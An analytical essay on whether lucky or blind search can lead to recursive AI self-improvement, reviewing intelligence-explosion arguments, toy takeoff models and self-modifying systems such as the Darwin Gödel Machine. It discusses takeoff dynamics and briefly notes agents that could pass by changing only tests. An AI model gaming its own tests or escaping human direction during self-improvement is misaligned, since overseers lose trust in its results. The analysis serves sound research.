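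Suppose people can create a system with δ times their own ability, where δ is greater than 1. That system can create one with at least δ times its own ability, and after *n* generations ability has grown by a factor of at least δ^n. With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

The formula doesn't specify how systems create other systems. In a footnote, Chalmers considers counting evolution, since less intelligent animals gave rise to more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and selection, but then limits "creation" to more direct mechanisms. This limit makes the thesis much easier to believe, because a better designer will plausibly design better machines. But if a system only makes random changes, greater intelligence doesn't improve those changes. It helps only if the system uses it to test more candidates, judge them more accurately or choose more wisely which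 ones to test, though a system that chooses this way is no longer searching blindly.

The thesis could also fail for designers. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent increase in intelligence that leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. However long that series runs, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers also parodies Good's argument by imagining a "superteacher" who trains even better teachers and sets off a "teaching explosion". One reason to doubt the parody is that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better. Chalmers thinks AI design may differ from teaching in this respect, but admits to having no conclusive argument.

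Chalmers also appeals to foresight when he considers whether progress might get stuck. A search by small steps can reach a point where every small step makes things worse. Chalmers thinks this is less likely when there are so many directions to try, and adds that designers can do some "hill-leaping", seeing a promising area some distance away and jumping to it. A blind search can also make large jumps, but it can't aim them at promising areas.

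### Extendible methods and lucky results

Chalmers supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at sex doesn't make people's babies more intelligent. Copying brains isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks simulated evolution is extendible, because people could soon improve the evolutionary algorithm and run it for longer. The New Atlantis reports a talk in which Chalmers called simulated evolution the most plausible way to get intelligence that amplifies itself.

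Whether simulated evolution is extendible depends on how lucky the first success was. Suppose a thousand laboratories each run an evolutionary search for a year, and one produces human-level AI. Each run then probably had about a one in a thousand chance of success. The winning laboratory has no reason to think its method is better than the others, and it would almost certainly fail if it started again from scratch. Even doubling the chance of success would leave a 99.8 percent chance of failure.

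The laboratory does have two advantages. First, it can copy the successful system, which preserves it even if nobody can find it again. In one small-scale case, a search of a language model's weights found an unusually good version that a later search of the same directions missed. Second, the laboratory can start its next search from the successful system, so it only has to find a further improvement nearby, without repeating the original luck. But the first success gives little evidence of how common such improvements are.

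Chalmers also argues that if the first human-level AI comes from a method that isn't extendible, that AI may soon help people find one that is. Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the second premise needs only a small extension, from human level to somewhat above it, and that more intelligent systems would then keep inventing new methods. From then on, the argument relies on the proportionality thesis, and therefore on the systems' ability to design new systems.

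### The process and its products

Read the Sequences' *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* gives Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which separates a process of improvement from the things it improves. Natural selection works by a fairly simple rule, but it has produced animals as complicated as cats. It builds on its own products, because each new adaptation makes others possible. Yet those products almost never change how natural selection itself works. Yudkowsky's exceptions are cells, DNA and sexual recombination, which are so rare and so powerful that biologists organize the history of life around them. (The organization of genomes, which makes mutations less destructive, arguably belongs on the list too.)

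Yudkowsky sees human progress in much the same way. Discoveries lead to more discoveries, and inventions such as writing and the scientific method have improved how people think, but the brain itself has stayed the same. The inventor of Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities based on evidence, couldn't rewire their own brain to follow it.

An AI that could rewrite all of itself would have no such fixed part. Yudkowsky expects that if the AI were weak, little would happen, just as little would happen if someone told a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain. He expects progress to take off if the AI fully understood its own code and design. This version of the argument requires more understanding than Good's or Chalmers's does, and a blind search wouldn't meet its conditions.

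Yudkowsky also considers the objection that each equal step forward might need exponentially more effort. He replies that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors and didn't take exponentially longer over each step. This is weak evidence, because nobody has a scale on which those steps are equal, and because people would find a successful line of descent in their past however unusual it was.

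*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots and sets a stricter standard of evidence. It counts a change to how a robot adapts as a meta-improvement only once the new method governs later attempts. To show recursive gains, researchers would also need evidence that successive changes of this kind each improved the adaptation that followed.

### Two systems with the same score

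Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each solve 50 percent of the problems on a benchmark, and each needs about 100 days to gain another five points. A reaches 55 percent through a lucky change to its weights. B reaches 55 percent by improving its search method so that it finds useful changes twice as fast. Their scores are the same, but if nothing else changes, A will need another 100 days to gain the next five points and B will need 50.

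What a change does to later searches is separate from how someone found it. If the lucky draw that changed A had made it better at proposing changes to itself, the change would have been a meta-level improvement, and A might have kept up with B. Conversely, an engineer who fully understands a system can design a change that helps with the benchmark and nothing else.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) offers a test that would distinguish A from B. A system shows recursive gain if it helps build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or the same amount of work yields a larger improvement. Recursive self-improvement requires this to continue from one generation to the next. In a series of equal improvements, if the first takes *w* steps of work and every generation saves at least one step, the savings can continue for at most *w* − 1 generations. To continue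 longer, the systems must make larger improvements or receive more outside information.

### A simple model of waiting times

A small model shows when a series of lucky improvements speeds up. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A search runs *r* trials a day, each with hit rate *p*, so the average wait for a success is 1/(*rp*) days. Each success then multiplies the trial rate by *s* and the hit rate by *q*. Usually *s* would be 1 or more, because a better system may run its tests faster, and *q* would be below 1, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. If the first wait is W₀, the average wait after *n* successes is

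Wₙ = W₀/(sq)^n.

The waits shrink only if *sq* is greater than 1. The table shows the average waits when the first is 100 days and *s* is 1.5.

| Improvement | Wait in days if q = 0.5 | Wait in days if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 133 | 83 |
| 3rd | 178 | 69 |
| 10th | 1,332 | 19 |
| 20th | 23,650 | 3 |

With *q* = 0.5, progress never stops, but ten improvements take about 14 years and twenty take about 260. With *q* = 0.8, the waits for infinitely many improvements add up to 100/(1 − 1/1.2) = 600 days. Luck makes little difference to that total, which has a standard deviation of about 180 days.

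No real search could make infinitely many improvements in 600 days. After fifty successes the trial rate would be 640 million times its starting value, and the next wait would be 16 minutes. Something would stop the process before then. An older argument about computer speed, which Chalmers traces to Ray Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, uses the same arithmetic. If AI systems design their own processors and double their speed every two years of their own working time, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the whole series takes four years.

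Acceleration in this model requires a source of faster trials, but it doesn't strictly require understanding, since the search is blind throughout. In the 100-bit puzzle, a correct bit doesn't speed up the search, so *s* is 1. Because *q* is below 1, each wait is longer than the one before. Even AlphaEvolve, a directed search, cut the training time of the model that writes its candidates by only 1 percent. If the whole search sped up by that much, *s* would be about 1.01, and the waits would shrink only if each success lowered the hit rate by less than 1 percent.

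A blind search also has no control over which kind of improvement it finds. Suppose some successes speed up the search by a factor of 1.5 and the rest leave its speed alone, while every success lowers the hit rate by a fifth. The wait between successes then shrinks in the long run only if more than 55 percent of successes speed up the search. According to Yudkowsky, only a handful of successes in the history of life have done so.

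Faster progress doesn't always mean that a system has got better at improving itself. When *q* is 0.8, each success takes 25 percent more trials than the last, even though the waits get shorter. Sunehag argues that progress can speed up in this way because more people and computers join in or share their results, even while comparable improvements need more and more work. If *s* comes from buying computers, the series fails Sunehag's test. If it comes from less work per trial, the series can pass, since 25 percent more trials at two-thirds of the work each is less work in total. Sunehag also cites Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, so a *q* below 1 seems realistic.

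### Feedback that takes time

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition for AI research as a whole. It uses the ratio

R = χa/σ.

Here *a* measures how much a gain in AI ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing and development, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows over later development cycles if R is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Without delays, the waiting-time model has the same threshold, with R = ln *s* / (−ln *q*). When *s* is 1.5, R is about 1.8 for *q* = 0.8 and about 0.6 for *q* = 0.5.

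In Burtsev's basic model, extra computers and researchers speed up progress without changing R. So a field can advance quickly without amplifying its own gains, or cross the threshold before anyone notices progress accelerating. Delay also limits how fast gains can grow. If a new model takes a year to develop and put to use in research, a small gain can grow at most R-fold in that year, however much research people do in the meantime.

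Laboratories also affect one another. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 on their own, and gains pass between them in both directions with a strength of 0.5, the pair has a combined R of 1.1, so together they amplify their gains even though neither could alone.

Burtsev expects progress within one approach to AI to get harder as the approach nears its limits, until R falls below 1. A major new idea could then extend those limits. A single lucky discovery, such as a new architecture, might therefore restart a process that many small improvements couldn't keep going.

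### Two simulations of blind self-improvement

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav, simulates an AI that searches for better versions of itself. Each point on a grid is a possible algorithm, and the point's height is that algorithm's intelligence. The heights come from a method for drawing mountain scenery, and the largest grid has 43 million points. In each of 2,048 rounds, the AI moves to a neighbouring point if that point is higher, then examines every point in a surrounding region and moves to the highest. Its computing resources also grow by 0.1 percent a round. A more intelligent AI searches a larger region, and in the published code, doubling its intelligence roughly quadruples the number of points it examines.

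Nine of the 14 runs had at least one sudden jump after the first round, and one jump made the AI about 16 times more intelligent. In another run, the algorithm's intelligence rose from 11 to 79, then 173, then 246 within four rounds. It then stayed at 246, and further gains came only from the growing resources.

The search is blind because the AI examines every nearby point without knowing which are better. It accelerates because niplav assumed that greater intelligence by itself allows more trials. In the waiting-time model, this makes *s* large until the AI has no higher points left to find, when *q* drops to zero. The simulation shows that the assumption can produce jumps, but it provides no evidence that the assumption is true. As niplav acknowledges, terrain is also a poor model of real algorithms, most of which would have no intelligence at all. Each landscape had only one run, and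 niplav later commented that they no longer endorsed the post very much.

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) gives a blind search a much better evaluator. Each program in the simulations is a random list of 10 to 100 other programs that it can propose, with a random probability for each, except that the first program can propose any of them. The current program proposes a successor, and the system switches to it if it has a better score. The score is the average number of further steps the system needs to reach the best program of all, so a program's score depends only on where it leads. In an example with four programs, one can never propose the best program, but it gets credit for often proposing another that can.

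Wang tested sets of up to about a million programs. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so doubling the set added only a fixed number of steps, whereas it would double the time needed for independent guessing. Random proposals can drive very efficient self-improvement if the evaluator's scores reflect which programs will lead to better ones. But Wang had to calculate the scores in advance, which took longer than checking every program to find the best. The evaluator supplied the knowledge, as the oracle did in Chaitin's model. Wang suggests scoring programs on sample design tasks instead, but the guarantees wouldn't hold for such a rough measure.

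### Starting, sustaining and accelerating

People who expect luck to lead to recursive self-improvement could mean that an undirected step can start the process, that undirected steps can keep progress going, or that they can accelerate it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

An undirected step could start recursive self-improvement. *Dalek* (2026) describes earlier work on a program that repeatedly revises itself with the help of a language model. The program's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. If self-improvement generally has a threshold like this, any change that takes a system across it will be enough, even if nobody understands the change. But a lucky step is likely to be enough only for a system that is already close to the threshold, and producing GPT-4 took a great deal of design and gradient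 descent.

Undirected steps can also sustain progress as long as some of them still produce improvements. Biological evolution has done this for billions of years. But such progress isn't recursive self-improvement if the search stays the same and each gain only provides a better starting point for the next.

Undirected steps can accelerate progress only if they keep improving the search itself enough to offset the falling hit rate, and if the evaluator keeps those improvements. Most evaluators score only current performance, so they reject a change that makes a system slightly worse at its tasks but much better at finding improvements. Evolution has the same problem, and Yudkowsky estimates that it improves its own workings very roughly once every hundred million years. Progress does accelerate in the simulations by niplav and Wang, but niplav assumed that greater intelligence widens the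 search, and Wang supplied an evaluator that had the answer built in.

### Handing over from blind search to design

Luck could more plausibly lead to acceleration through a handover, in which a blind search produces a system that then improves things by design. Human evolution is an example. It produced brains that could learn and plan, and people used those abilities to develop technology far faster than evolution had changed their bodies.

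Some people expect AI training to end in a similar jump, which they call the "sharp left turn". Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the human jump had a special cause. Animals learn all their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Pope calculates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than it could have through evolution.

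AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing into training one large model rather than searching over millions of small ones that they delete after each round. Pope concludes that no AI could release a hidden reserve a billion times larger than the resources already in use. AI progress might still accelerate sharply once AI systems do more AI research than people do or collect their own training data, but Pope expects a smaller jump than the one that culture produced.

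Pope's objection is a convincing warning against using human history to predict how sudden a handover will be. It isn't evidence against a handover itself, or against the fact that a blind process once produced designers. Gradient descent, rather than blind search, produced the AI systems that now write code and run experiments, so the handover in AI research is mostly from one kind of directed search to another.

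Some of what today's AI systems produce already passes to their successors, much as people pass culture to the next generation. Sunehag notes that GitHub, a site where programmers store code, recorded 7.38 billion sets of changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. People and AI agents increasingly write this code together, and developers select some of it to train new models.

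The handover so far is partial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The figure isn't a value of *s*, because eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many improvements. People still choose the research goals, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the Oxford researcher Kayla Blomquist says that responsibility may pass to AI so gradually that no model is obviously the last one people built.

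### Current critics

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea of AI systems producing better and better AI by themselves "nonsense" in a 2026 email to Live Science. Bentley pointed out that computer systems have improved themselves for decades through evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. Doing the research needed to create a more powerful successor is much harder. Bentley also argued that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can improve its training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

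The history supports Bentley on the first point, since decades of object-level improvement by evolutionary methods haven't led to a takeoff. The list of requirements seems too strict, because a gain in one part of the process can speed up the whole. But the parts that don't improve limit the speedup. Suppose 20 of the first 100 days in the waiting-time model are spent building hardware and testing in the real world, and no improvement shortens them. With *sq* = 1.2, the first three waits are 100, 87 and 76 days, and later waits never fall below 20. Progress still speeds up at first, but infinitely many improvements no longer fit into 600 days or any other finite time.

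In Der Spiegel (2026), a critic named Yang gives two reasons why current systems fall short of genuine recursive self-improvement. One is that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Blind search could do without that decision because it can try changes anywhere, but many more of its trials would fail. Yang's other reason is that AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results, so developers have to check its code line by line. Blind search doesn't solve this problem. It relies on the evaluator even more than design does, because only the evaluator separates its few improvements from its many failures.

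## Systems that change themselves and keep what works

Most evaluators score only current performance. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland developed the success-story algorithm, which decides whether to keep a change based on everything that happens after it, including what later changes achieve. The algorithm, which Schmidhuber and colleagues tested in 1997, therefore also rewards changes that make later improvements easier to find. It works with any source of changes, blind or directed.

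### The success-story algorithm

The learner has a single life that never restarts, so the time it spends on learning and testing counts against it. R(*t*) is the total reward it has earned by time *t*. Its behaviour depends on a policy, such as a list of probabilities for choosing each instruction. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Before each change to the policy, the learner saves the old values on a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest entry first.
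2. At each check, it calculates the reward per unit of time since the newest surviving batch of changes began. (A batch is all the changes made between two checks.)
3. It compares this rate with the rate since the previous surviving batch began, or since the start of its life if there is no earlier batch.
4. If the newer rate is higher, the batch stays, and a new one begins.
5. If not, the learner restores the old values and repeats the comparison with the next batch down.

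If the surviving batches began at times t₁, t₂, …, t_V, a check at time *t* therefore guarantees that

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(t_V))/(t − t_V).

For example, suppose a learner earns 10 points in its first 100 hours and then makes change A. By hour 200 it has 22 points, so it keeps A and makes change B. By hour 300 it has 40 points. It has earned 0.133 points an hour over its whole life, 0.15 since A and 0.18 since B, so it keeps both changes. If it had only 32 points at hour 300, the rate since B would be 0.10, which is below the 0.11 since A, and the learner would undo B. It would keep A, because 0.11 is above its lifetime average of 0.107.

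The rate since A includes every point earned after B. If B worked only because A had made it possible, A shares the credit, and its rate rises from 0.12 at hour 200 to 0.15 at hour 300. The algorithm can therefore reward a change that helps by making later changes work better, which an ordinary benchmark score can't do.

The credit is crude, though. A useless change gets the same credit if it happens to come just before a good one, or just before the tasks get easier. The learner lives through each history only once, so it can't find out what would have happened without the change. A change that slows the learner down at first will also be lost if a check comes before the benefits do. (One version of the learner can postpone its own checks, which helps with this.)

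Schmidhuber and colleagues count a system as having learned to learn only if it measures how early learning affects later learning and has a method for using those measurements to improve how it learns, so a system that improves merely by luck doesn't qualify.

### Seven goals in a maze

Schmidhuber and colleagues first combined the algorithm with an adaptive form of Levin search. Plain Levin search, which tries short, fast programs first, starts every task from scratch. The adaptive form raises the probability of each instruction in a successful program from P to P + γ(1 − P), where γ is the learning rate, and multiplies the probabilities of the alternatives by 1 − γ. With nine equally likely instructions and γ = 0.2, the probability of the successful one rises from 0.11 to 0.29, and a program of four such instructions becomes about 46 times as likely.

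The test was a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. The learner had to find the first four goals in ten successive rounds, then the first five, then six, then all seven. In one version it reset its probabilities whenever the set of goals grew, and in the other it kept them. The table gives the number of steps it needed in the first round with all seven goals, with the best learning rate for each method.

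| Method | Resetting | Keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 27.8 million | 27.8 million |
| Adaptive Levin search | 650,000 | 289,000 |
| Adaptive Levin search with the success-story algorithm | 405,000 | 230,000 |

Schmidhuber and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 40 times over plain Levin search. On these figures, the full system was 69 times faster when the learner reset its probabilities and 121 times faster when it kept them. Most of the speed-up came from adaptive search, which alone was 43 and 96 times faster, respectively. The success-story algorithm improved reliability more than speed. When the learner kept its probabilities, adaptive search alone failed on many goals unless the learning rate was small. With the algorithm added, it found every goal at all 95 learning rates tried.

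Few changes survived. The version that reset its probabilities ended with 61 changes still in force, and the version that kept its probabilities ended with 63. Without the undo rule, the totals were 377 and 996, which gives survival rates of about 16 and 6 percent. These rates are approximate because runs with and without the rule didn't make the same changes.

A change that the algorithm later undoes may have been useful when the learner made it. For instance, after finding the fifth goal, the learner strongly favoured the instructions in the shortest program that reached it. The sixth goal needed a rather different program, and the search went a long time without a reward. The algorithm then undid some of the earlier changes, which made the right instruction more likely again and sped up the search.

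### A learner that makes random changes to itself

A second experiment comes closer to blind self-improvement. The learner chose simple instructions using a table of probabilities, and one instruction raised a probability in that table by 15 percent. Every instruction was equally likely at the start, so the learner initially changed itself at random. Changes to the table then affected how it made later changes.

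The learner had to calculate x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. It got a reward only for a correct answer, and the harder functions became more common as it improved. After about 100 million trials it could calculate the eighth power almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search on that function alone would have needed about 10^17 trials, a billion times as many. The speed-up therefore includes the help the learner got from the easier tasks, which provided partial credit, much as counting correct bits does in the 100-bit puzzle.

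The learner made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which about 200 remained at the end. It used the self-changing instruction much more often soon after the start, and much less once little was left to learn. But Schmidhuber and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much its self-changes had made it better at changing itself. The experiment shows that blind self-changes can add up to progress when a good rule removes the failures, at least on small problems that people have arranged in a helpful order.

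Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that rewards will keep rising or that the learner will find the best policy. Nor does it give an estimate of how fast the learner will improve, which depends on the environment and on the instructions people supply. In a world without regularities, no permanent change can be justified, so the learner can satisfy the inequality only by keeping no changes. For simple mazes where the learner can see exactly where it is, standard methods are already efficient and the algorithm adds little.

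### Proof before change

The success-story algorithm tries a change and then evaluates it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, instead proposed a machine that changes its own software only after proving that the change will be useful.

The machine starts with a program for its tasks and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its software, its goal, the resources each computation uses and the available information about its environment. Alongside its ordinary work, it searches for a new program and a proof that switching to that program now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for something better. Once it finds both, it switches. The switch can replace any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

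A proof can replace a test that would take too long. Directly measuring how a change affects the rest of a machine's lifetime would take that whole lifetime, leaving no time to try anything else. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The robot may be able to prove that it should leave at once, and work out the details of the route later.

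The machine's main weakness is that it must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss some good changes even with unlimited computing power, and many more with limited power. The benefit of most changes to AI systems also depends on facts about data and tasks that nobody has written down as axioms. A Gödel machine would have had to ignore improvements like Shazeer's gating, whose success is unexplained.

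Even with the proof requirement, the machine still searches blindly, since Schmidhuber's suggested way of looking for proofs is a variant of Levin search. It could find a good change by chance, and the proof requirement would stop it from keeping a bad one, so the design is an extreme case of relying on the evaluator.

### Searching faster by reusing old programs

A year earlier, Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* had described a practical system, OOPS, for solving a series of tasks. When OOPS solves a task, it stores the successful program permanently. It then spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh programs. A fresh program can copy stored code. It can also change the probabilities of its own remaining instructions, so part of a program can direct the search for the rest.

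The main test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks, but a very short program can generate them all. Starting from scratch, OOPS couldn't solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week.

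Schmidhuber then had the system start with 30 easier tasks, in which it had to write *n* ones followed by *n* twos. It solved these in about 0.3 days by finding a program that calls itself. Within about three more days, it found a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks. The first three of the program's ten instructions raised the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, and the other seven solved the puzzle.

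Schmidhuber calculated that the ten-instruction program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11), while the last seven instructions had a probability of only 4.5 × 10^(−14) without the earlier solution. By his estimate, the earlier solution made the search about a thousand times faster, reducing it from years to days. Nobody ran the slower search to the end, but the failed week-long attempt is consistent with this estimate. The speedup is a clear meta-level gain, because one success made a later one much easier to find.

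People's choices mattered even more. Schmidhuber had given OOPS 73 instructions and made some of the useful ones more likely from the start. If he had supplied only the seven instructions the solution needed, the solution's probability would have been 1.2 × 10^(−6), about 13,000 times higher than with the learned shortcut. OOPS also depends on someone to choose the tasks and their order. Solving a badly chosen series can take longer than solving the final task alone.

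### Language models that edit their own software

Language models made self-changing software much more practical because they can suggest sensible edits. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer. It starts with a short program, called an improver, that takes another program, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. They scored each new improver by the quality of the programs it produced for other tasks. The method worked with GPT-4 but not with weaker models.

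Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to agents that write software. They replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes will help. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

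1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

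The chance of picking a parent depends on its score α, between 0 and 1, and on how many working children *n* it already has. Its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for a childless agent that solves 20 percent. After the better agent has had ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, so the system is about equally likely to pick either. Weak agents always keep some chance.

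The archive addresses the problem that the success-story algorithm was meant to solve. The algorithm gives an early change credit for later gains, while the archive keeps every working agent, so a change that looks bad at first can still turn out to be useful. Performance fell twice in the line of agents that led to the best one in the main experiment.

The proposals were well informed, because the model that suggested them, OpenAI's o1, saw the failed attempt, the test results and even the hidden tests used to score that attempt. One change in the best agent's history made the agent check whether it had edited any source files, and start again if it had produced nothing or had changed only the tests. Other changes let it view selected lines of a file, replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and choose the best of several attempts. A better editing tool also helps the agent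 change its own code, and so improves its ability to improve itself.

### What the comparison runs show

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, up from 20.0 percent for the first agent. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0 percent of the same sample. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed, and repeated the comparison on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages.

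| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one poor change held back everything after it. A version that kept the archive but always chose the best agent from it scored about ten points lower on SWE-bench than the full version, which suggests that some useful changes came from agents that weren't the best at the time.

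In the most interesting version for recursive self-improvement, the first agent made every change. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement didn't depend on agents getting better at changing themselves. The other 11 points are evidence that getting better at it did help. In the full system, 51.3 percent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the first agent made every change. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 working agents instead of 26.

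The full system also cost more, at about $22,000 for a run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for the version with an unchanging first agent. Each working agent cost about $540 in the full system and $385 in the simpler one. Some of the difference is because working agents go on to longer tests, but the better agents also used more computing per task. In terms of the waiting-time model, the full system had a higher hit rate but ran fewer trials per dollar. A larger budget wouldn't necessarily have let the simpler version catch up, though, because its gains had tapered off.

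These comparisons rest on few runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Selecting the best agent by its score also inflates that score somewhat, because high scores are partly luck. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7 percent on the full set.

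The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. When Zhang and colleagues tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the tasks in the agent evolved on SWE-bench and 19.0 percent in the first agent. With either of two other models, the agent evolved on Polyglot did only about one percentage point better than the first agent. Evidently only some of the changes the search found help models other than the one it started with.

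### Letting the search process change too

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite an agent's code but not the archive, the sampling rule or the benchmark. Several later systems remove some of these restrictions. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) divides the work of such systems into seven operations: selecting a parent, running it, analysing the results, changing it, checking the change, deciding whether to admit the new version, and recording what happened. People can set each operation in advance, or a system could improve it.

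Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how the search values a parent by using clade-level metaproductivity, a measure based on an agent and all its descendants (its clade). An agent with a mediocre score can rank highly if its descendants do well. This revives the success-story algorithm's idea of giving early changes credit for later ones. Ren and colleagues also describe Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and revises its own tools while working on a task instead of between rounds of testing.

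Hyperagents, another 2026 successor, makes both the agents and the procedure for changing them editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent with gains across several fields. *RSIHub* (2026) provides a version of Hyperagents for comparison with similar methods. This version can change both the agent and selected operations of the search, while a simple hill-climbing method in the same collection changes only the agent.

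*FreeEvolve* (2026) goes further and has no fixed loop. A Claude model chooses how to run a series of experiments to improve another agent, and a second level of learning uses the outcomes to revise how it runs the next series. In four environments, the system matched or beat methods whose loops people designed. It also improved with experience, and it carried forward a way of running experiments rather than facts about a particular task. This is better evidence of meta-level improvement than a higher benchmark score would be. But the learning consists of a capable language model reflecting on results, so we can infer little from it about random changes.

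Other systems change how models are trained. *EvoTrainer* (2026) revises both a model and the tools it uses to diagnose problems in that model's training. On a software task with a 9-billion-weight model, it scored 4.39 points higher than a training method designed by people, though people set up the workspace and approved the expensive steps. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved all three of the training methods they started with by combining and transferring known techniques. They produced nothing as structurally new as the Transformer.

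### Four rounds of training a larger model

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these training experiments. A system at Amazon ran the post-training of a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights for several weeks without human intervention. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents wrote training code, prepared data, ran the training and tested the results. One repeated the standard method to show how much scores varied by chance, while the other seven tried different changes. Another agent then summarized the results, and a separate one rewrote the plan for the next round.

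The goal was a high score in a public competition on logic puzzles. The internal score came from the system's own tests.

| Round | Internal score | Competition score | Gain in competition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The final score placed the system eighth among about 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. The gains didn't speed up, though two-decimal scores are a blunt measure and each point may be harder to gain near the top.

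The design also left little room for it. Every round started from the same software, which people had checked and which no winning version ever replaced. Only the plan changed, including the recommended settings and a list of ideas to skip. The design doesn't make the newly trained model one of the research agents, so a better model doesn't lead to better research.

Shi and colleagues had first tried a system closer to a human team, in which specialized agents built on each other's unfinished work. It failed, and they blame the build-up of unnoticed random variation. Cumulative selection requires a score that reliably separates real improvements from lucky results. When each trial is expensive and noisy, the system may build on a change that only scored well by chance.

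The agents had raised the internal score to record levels, mainly by training on one weak type of puzzle, but the competition score had barely moved. In the third round, the system began to look for changes that might raise the competition score while lowering the internal score. In the fourth round, the competition score rose and the internal score fell. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, because the system revised what it counted as evidence.

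The meta-level change was useful, but people had prompted it. Their fixed instructions already told the planning agent to treat the competition score as authoritative and to watch for a gap between the two. The system also checked the competition's public ranking after every round, so its final score comes from a test that had guided the search. Shi and colleagues note that their results come from a single campaign that nobody has repeated. They later ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, which shows that it can operate at that size but not how good the results are.

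### Where improvement sped up

| System | What can change | What stays fixed | Source of changes | Did later improvements come faster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm with adaptive Levin search | Instruction probabilities | Instructions, rewards, learning rule, keeping rule | A rule that favours instructions from past solutions | Yes, on related maze goals |
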